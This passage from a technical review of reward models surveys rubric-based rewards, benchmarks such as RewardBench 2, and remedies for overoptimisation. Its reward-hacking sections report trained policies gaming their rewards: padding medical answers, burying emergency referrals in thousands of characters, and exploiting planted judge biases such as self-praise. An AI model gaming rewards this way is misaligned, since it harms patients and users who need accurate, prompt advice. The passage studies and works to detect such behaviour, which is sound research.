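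Training had the effect expected from this imbalance. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, but its score on correctness and omission criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. Average answer length rose from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by retraining the policy with a better-balanced rubric.

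The judging instructions also account for part of the reversal. Judges without a rubric had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The correctness scale was based on the number of errors, not their rate, so an answer with one error in ten claims would get about 5, and an answer with three errors in thirty would get 3. Answers that met more of the criteria for including particular content tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was not higher. A patient who acts on a false claim is still worse off, but the lower ratings don't necessarily mean that the policy had less medical knowledge.

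A stronger training judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The fall was also smaller with HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and omission criteria. But most of the weight is still for including things, so a HealthBench score can rise while conciseness and accuracy decline in the same way. This is a reason for caution about rubric methods whose main evidence of success is a HealthBench score.

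### When extra advice makes up for a missed step

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the usual weighted sum of criteria causes much of the damage, even when the criteria are good. Its authors trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with summed criteria, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

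The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which prohibited burying the referral in text. In another case, the instruction to call emergency services first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

The authors then edited the starting model's answers to 300 medical prompts to measure how each change affected the summed reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about a point, so the 0.3 and 0.9 changes are too small to matter. If these effects add up, a policy can drop the key recommendation, mention one more item and still gain about 6 points.

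### Grouping criteria that belong together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. Each group corresponds to a stage of the task, such as ruling out an emergency. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

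I_k is the set of criteria in group k, q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and w̃_k is the group's combined weight. Each group also has a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer lose the group's entire weight. In practice, the judge reads one description of the whole group and gives one verdict.

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has five equally weighted criteria. Two are about when to get help: saying that a young baby needs to see a doctor, and listing the emergency signs. Three are about care at home: measuring temperature, giving fluids and explaining common causes. A short answer meets only the two criteria about getting help. A long one lists the emergency signs and covers temperature and fluids, but never says that the baby needs a doctor.

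| Answer | Summed criteria | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Long answer | 0.6 | 0 |
| Long answer that also explains common causes | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With grouping, the short answer ranks above the first long one. But the group scores are still added together, so an answer can make up for failing to send the baby to a doctor by covering home care completely.

Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has three equal criteria and the policy meets each of the other two 30% of the time, independently. Learning to meet the third then adds 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27 times what it would add in a sum. If the policy meets the others 90% of the time, it adds 2.43 times what it would in a sum. The policy therefore gains more from completing a nearly complete group than from meeting isolated criteria.

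The table shows the medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed criteria, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

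Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but barely improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum contributes to the drop. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning much.

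ProRubric still leaves appropriateness 17 points below the starting model's. It also has little advantage over simpler methods in medicine, where a judge that reads the original rubric and gives one overall score, the implicit method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, does just as well. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the methods that kept the original wording, including this one, recovered at most 3.2. For medical answers, supervised fine-tuning on example responses beat all the rubric rewards, with an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

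The findings of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are compatible with the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues gave, although the paper presents them as an alternative. Changing only the aggregation recovered less than 40% of the medical loss, so gaps in the rubrics could account for much of the rest. ProRubric's failure clauses also add penalties for errors that the original criteria missed, and removing those clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

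The paper also shows that judgements made without a rubric can depend heavily on the judge. In science, one of its two judges preferred the starting model to the policy trained on summed criteria in 1.2% of pairs, while the other did in 90.3%. Both judges preferred the starting model in medicine but strongly preferred the trained policy in writing, where appropriateness also rose by 16 points, so the harm from using a weighted sum varies by domain.

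### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking starts, and a judge may have several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by giving a judge a bias they had chosen:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

J_clean is the judge's ordinary score, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a particular habit in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The four habits were using certain words, adding phrases of blessing, praising the answer itself, and following a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a bias toward each habit on medical prompts from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with detailed instructions. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the two scores had diverged and the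 habit had become common in high-scoring answers.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. Its timing depended on how common the habit was in good answers at the start. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the habit appearing in a successful answer divided by the odds of it appearing in an unsuccessful one. If 10% of successful answers and 18% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is about 0.5.

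| Training prompts | Habit | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, hacking began earlier in runs with a higher ratio. A likely reason is that training reinforces good answers along with any habits they happen to contain. Three runs per dataset are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests a short test run may miss biases that only matter after several hundred steps.

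Most habits spread quickly once hacking began. The format was an exception, probably because it was hard to produce. When asked directly, the starting model followed it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other habits. Hacking could also greatly reduce performance. Training with the clean score raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

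Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a language-model agent that looks for hacking in training logs. The agent sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed and searches for the step where the change began. The best version was off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them in the gradual format case. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking with a single planted cause, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would separate several biases.

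### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) therefore removes a random part of each rubric whenever it calculates a training reward. An answer's reward is the share of the remaining criteria, by weight, that it meets. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other. A new random selection is made the next time the prompt appears in training.

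On average, dropout favours the same answers as the full rubric, but it adds noise, especially to answers whose lead depends on a few heavily weighted criteria. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points because of a single criterion and another leads by 6 because of six criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the variance is 9 for the first lead and 1.5 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than narrow shortcuts. Yang, Guo and colleagues call this an intuition and don't claim to have established it.

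The study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, provided the reference score on other benchmarks. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. HealthBench-Hard tested medicine, and ResearchQA tested science.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
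|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing to train with dropout, but finding the peak requires an expensive judge or some other signal, such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Each setting had only one run, so the differences of one or two points in medicine could be chance, though the gain in science is more convincing.

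Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best, and a rate of 60% was slightly worse than no dropout. POW3R, a different method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a prompt's answers, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. This may be because it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria both require clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, they disappear together only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the pair disappears 50% of the time. Block Dropout raised the reference score further in both subjects and for all three model sizes.

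### Attacking a rubric before training

Another remedy is to find and fix a rubric's weaknesses before the policy can exploit them. RubricArmor (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Armor*) starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt alone. An attacker, also a language model, writes an answer meant to pass every criterion despite a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision must lower the bad answer's score without removing valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted change.

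In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until a revision adds the missing check. In another example, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what a correct one contains, so a wrong definition passes.

The researchers tested rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the unrevised rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one test, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than longer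 lists.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some leads were small. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best competing rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, its lead over the next-best method was only 0.3 points.

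These results show that the rubrics were better, but they are indirect evidence about reward hacking because the paper doesn't track a proxy and a reference reward through training. The attacker also has to predict how a policy will exploit the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls a language model had predicted made no difference to their results. RubricArmor's attacks are better grounded, since each is a complete answer that gets full marks, but a policy in training tries far more answers than seven rounds of attacks can cover.

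### What written criteria change

Unlike a single score, a rubric reward usually comes with a separate judgment on each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues used these judgments to trace thousands of false credits to three kinds of mistake. Developers can also find some weaknesses before training. In the edited medical answers, for example, merely mentioning an item added more to the score than the most important recommendation did. Developers can then split a compound criterion, regroup the rubric or add a missing check.

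None of this has prevented overoptimisation. In the dropout experiments, the reference scores rose, peaked and fell much as they had with learned reward models in 2022. The remedies that researchers tracked throughout training only slowed the decline. Separate criteria make errors easier to find and correct, but they also give the policy many ways to earn reward, some of which will be much easier than writing a good answer.

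## How reward models are compared

Researchers compare these designs using three kinds of test, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on another. Most published comparisons do not isolate the effect of the design, because the models also differ in training data, base model and size.

### Three tests

The easiest test to run is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often the reward model scores the better response higher. InstructGPT's 72.4% was this kind of accuracy. *RewardBench* (2024), which several earlier results relied on, contains 2,985 such comparisons. A high score shows that the reward model agrees with the dataset's labels on the dataset's responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, reports that a judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, but notes that this doesn't establish agreement with people about the stories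 a policy writes after optimisation.

Best-of-n selection tests a reward model on a particular policy's responses. The reward model scores n responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one is checked against a separate measure, such as a known correct answer. Only the order of the scores affects the result. The policy isn't trained during the test, so the test can't show whether the policy would learn to exploit the reward.

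Training a policy on the reward is the most direct test, but the result depends on more than the reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used one reward model to train the same starting policy with two algorithms. The policy's score on Arena-Hard rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. A researcher who had tried only PPO might have blamed the reward model for the small gain. The test also takes a lot of computing time. Training a Bradley-Terry reward model took 8 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, while PPO took 50 hours and REINFORCE took 64.

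### What else differs between reward models

New training data can matter more than a new design. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists two versions of Skywork's single-score reward model, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first scores 73.1 on the benchmark, and the second, trained on new data, scores 84.1. This 11-point difference is larger than the 2-point difference between the second version and the best model of the other leading design, a judge that scores 82.1.

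A reward model's performance also depends on its base model. Malik and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models and found that those built on Qwen2.5-7B were better at mathematics than models ten times the size built on Llama 3.1. For some skills, the base model affected performance far more than the preference data did.

Test labels can also favour a model trained on judgements from the same source. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model beat Nvidia's best model by 5.7 points on RewardBench's hardest chat category. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues split the category by labeller and found that the two models were within about 2 points of each other on the human-labelled parts, but that Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points on the parts GPT-4 had labelled. The training data for Skywork's model seems to have included GPT-4's judgements.

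### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* was designed to remove most of these differences. Its annotators gave each response the five HelpSteer2 ratings, then compared the two responses to each prompt, marking one as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but couldn't call a tie. The researchers filtered these judgements in the same way as the ratings and also dropped pairs with no overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs. They trained every reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

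The strength of a preference is information that the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty ignores. The researchers therefore also tried a scaled version:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where m is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. If the better response leads by 1 point, the penalty is 0.31 for a slight preference and 0.94 for a strong one, so training pushes harder to widen the second gap.

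| Reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Five ratings, combined with weights | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Single score, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Single score, scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating first, then scaled preferences | 93.7 |
| Pairwise judge that writes a justification | 88.1 |
| Pairwise judge that gives only its choice | 90.0 |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotations. Their results support this, since the 0.3-point difference between the best rating model and the best preference model could easily be chance. With about 3,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes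 small differences even less reliable.

The ratings and preferences don't cover exactly the same responses. HelpSteer2 has ratings for about 21,000 responses, but the filtered preferences cover about 14,000 because they exclude pairs without a clear winner. The study also compares the designs only on accuracy. It doesn't train two policies from the same base model, one on ratings and the other on preferences.

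Training on both ratings and preferences worked best, as it later did in SMORM. The improvement seems to come from information in the preferences that the ratings lack. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. When the researchers replaced the real preferences with ones calculated from the ratings, the second stage of training did not improve the model, which scored 92.9.

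The pairwise judges did worst, and training them on people's written reasons made them less accurate than training them on the choice alone. But they were trained on only about 6,600 examples, written without a fixed format, and the researchers caution that a larger or more structured dataset could change the result.

### Later comparisons with judges and written criteria

Two later studies used HelpSteer3, a larger Nvidia dataset with about 40,000 pairs and written feedback on the responses. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn this feedback into yes/no principles, such as whether code is readable. It kept a principle only if every annotator of the response had raised something similar, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. The majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of 126 checked examples.

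A reward model then learned to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that such models can outperform a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. However, the principles came from paragraphs of feedback, while the Bradley-Terry model learned only from preferences, so either the extra information or the yes/no format could explain the gain.

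The other study, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained single-score models and pairwise judges from the same base models. This time the judges ranked responses much more accurately on two benchmarks. The judges had also learned from the written feedback, so the data again favoured them. But their advantage mostly disappeared in reinforcement learning. The table shows policies trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

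| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability that the response beats a reference | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Number of other responses it beats, according to the judge | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |

The second and third rows use the same judge. Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain that after a judge has written out its reasoning, it gives its choice a probability close to 1. Two responses of different quality might both have a 0.99 probability of beating the reference and so earn the same reward. Counting each response's wins against the rest separates them, because one may win six comparisons and the other only three, but this takes many more calls to the judge.

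A similar change helped rubrics in *MatrixReward* (2026), where policies averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks when a judge compared responses with each other on every criterion, and 57.9 when it scored each response separately. In these studies, how developers turned a judge's verdicts into a reward mattered more than whether they replaced a single-score model with a judge.

Generative reward models may have an advantage on unfamiliar text. *GRAM* (2025) found that a single-score model was more accurate on test data similar to its training data, while a generative model was more accurate on other data. This could matter late in the policy's training, when its responses differ most from the data the reward model was trained on.

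### How RewardBench 2 works

By 2025, the best models scored above 90% on the first RewardBench, which made them hard to tell apart. Malik and colleagues built a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. They also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations, so that a model couldn't score well just because it had seen them before.

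| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers identified the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed on its accuracy |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | The other responses answered a slightly altered prompt |
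| Ties | 102 | Manual check of several correct answers |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green. The overall score is the average of the six domains.

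Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Much of the drop may come from having four responses to compare instead of two. If a model is right about 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will rank the correct response above all three wrong ones 73% of the time (0.9³). Scores on the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly, and neither can scores on the same benchmark if it was used in different ways. For example, *R-Align* (2026) reports 87.9 on RewardBench 2 for Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model used as a judge, but the responses were compared in pairs.

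The next table lists strong results for each type, from Malik and colleagues' paper and from a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026).

| Type | Reward model | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 |
| Judge with written rubrics | Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-32B | 82.3 |
| Judge trained to check written criteria | LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | 82.1 |
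| General language model used as a judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 |
| Judge trained to reason before choosing | RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | 71.0 |

A small single-score model still outperforms these much larger judges, although Google has released stronger models since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages also do not show the large differences between domains. Gemini scored higher than Skywork in mathematics (89.8 to 77.6) but lower in safety (88.1 to 96.7).

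Written criteria help most with precise instructions. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), learned rubrics scored 81.9 in that domain and Skywork scored 64.1. In safety, for which Skywork had special training data, the rubrics scored only 72.4. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a rubric-based judge also led on every test of instruction-following but trailed 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges on general chat, 85.4 to 95.3. Neither paper compared models trained on the same data.

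### Predicting selection and training results

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. In the best-of-16 test, they used each of 113 reward models to pick one of 16 answers from the same policy for each task in seven sets. The benchmark scores correlated strongly with the task results (0.87). But the models ranged widely in quality, so the benchmark may be less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

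Training results were much harder to predict. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. They reported results for the best saved version of each policy, so the test doesn't show which reward models would still have produced good policies after longer training.

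Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policies trained with them. Policies did worst when they and their reward models had different starting points, even if both descended from the same version of Llama. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model close to the policy, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

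Other studies also found that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark does not reliably predict the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with them. *R-Align* used two judges with similar benchmark accuracy to train copies of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

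### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure how well a reward model separates the policy's own responses. Their measure is reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses y and y′ from the policy:

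$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, E_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose a policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | Probability | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, a mediocre answer | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| C, nonsense | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both models rank all three pairs correctly and use the whole range from 0 to 1. But the reward variance is 0.162 for Model 1 and 0.010 for Model 2. Model 2's variance is lower because almost all of its range lies between the score of a response that the policy hardly ever gives and the scores of the others.

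In the simplest policy, each response has one adjustable number that sets its probability. Reinforcement learning changes this number by the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With Model 1, the average is 0.598, so A's number rises by 0.201 and B's falls by 0.195. With Model 2, the average is 0.980, so A's number rises by 0.0099 and B's falls by 0.0001. The policy therefore starts to favour A over B about 40 times more slowly with Model 2. Best-of-n selection would work equally well with either model, because both give A the highest score.

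Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for any given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would also raise the variance, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

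GRPO can partly remove the problem by normalising rewards within each group. In a group containing only A and B, each would get the same advantage under either model in the example. If the group also contained C, the difference between A's and B's advantages would again be tiny under Model 2.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. They varied how many of each reward model's training pairs came from the policy. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

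| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one made to learn slowly, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general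 rule.

The last two columns show that a benchmark can also misrank reward models if it tests them on other models' responses. On those responses, the reward model in the third row is 13 points ahead of the one in the first, but it is less accurate on the responses it has to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models worked poorly in training and tended to cause reward hacking.

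High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward. The best reward model depended on the policy, because a model that separates one policy's responses may give another policy's responses nearly equal scores. This may help explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results when the reward model and the policy had different starting points.

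Accuracy tests also count every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors do no harm in training and a few help. Its adjusted measure, which gives more weight to harmful errors, usually predicts training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation can be weak. Developers therefore still have to train a policy to find out how well a reward works.

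### The designs side by side

The table below combines these results with those from earlier sections. The RewardBench scores in the first three rows come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* and can be compared with each other. The other figures come from different tests.

| Design | Data needed | Cost per score | Best evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Choices between responses, from thousands of pairs to millions | One reading of the response | 92.7 on RewardBench with matched data; 84.1 on RewardBench 2 |
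| Pairwise | The same choices, sometimes with written reasons | One reading per pair, plus up to hundreds of tokens if the judge explains its choice; 120 pairs to compare 16 responses fully | 90.0 on RewardBench with matched data; better than a single score at ranking in *RRC*, with extra written feedback |
| Attribute | Ratings on a fixed scale, preferably from several people per response | One reading for all the ratings | 92.4 on RewardBench with five ratings; 93.0 with helpfulness alone |
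| Rule classifier | Human labels for each rule; 14,576 dialogues for Sparrow | One short question per rule, with shared computation for the dialogue | AUC of 0.85 for Sparrow's classifier and 0.77 for a general one, on 161 dialogues |
| Rubric | Written criteria, often for each prompt, and a capable judge; few or no human ratings | One judgement per criterion, or one for the whole rubric | 82.3 on RewardBench 2; strongest on precise instructions and weak on safety in *Support Vector Rubrics* |
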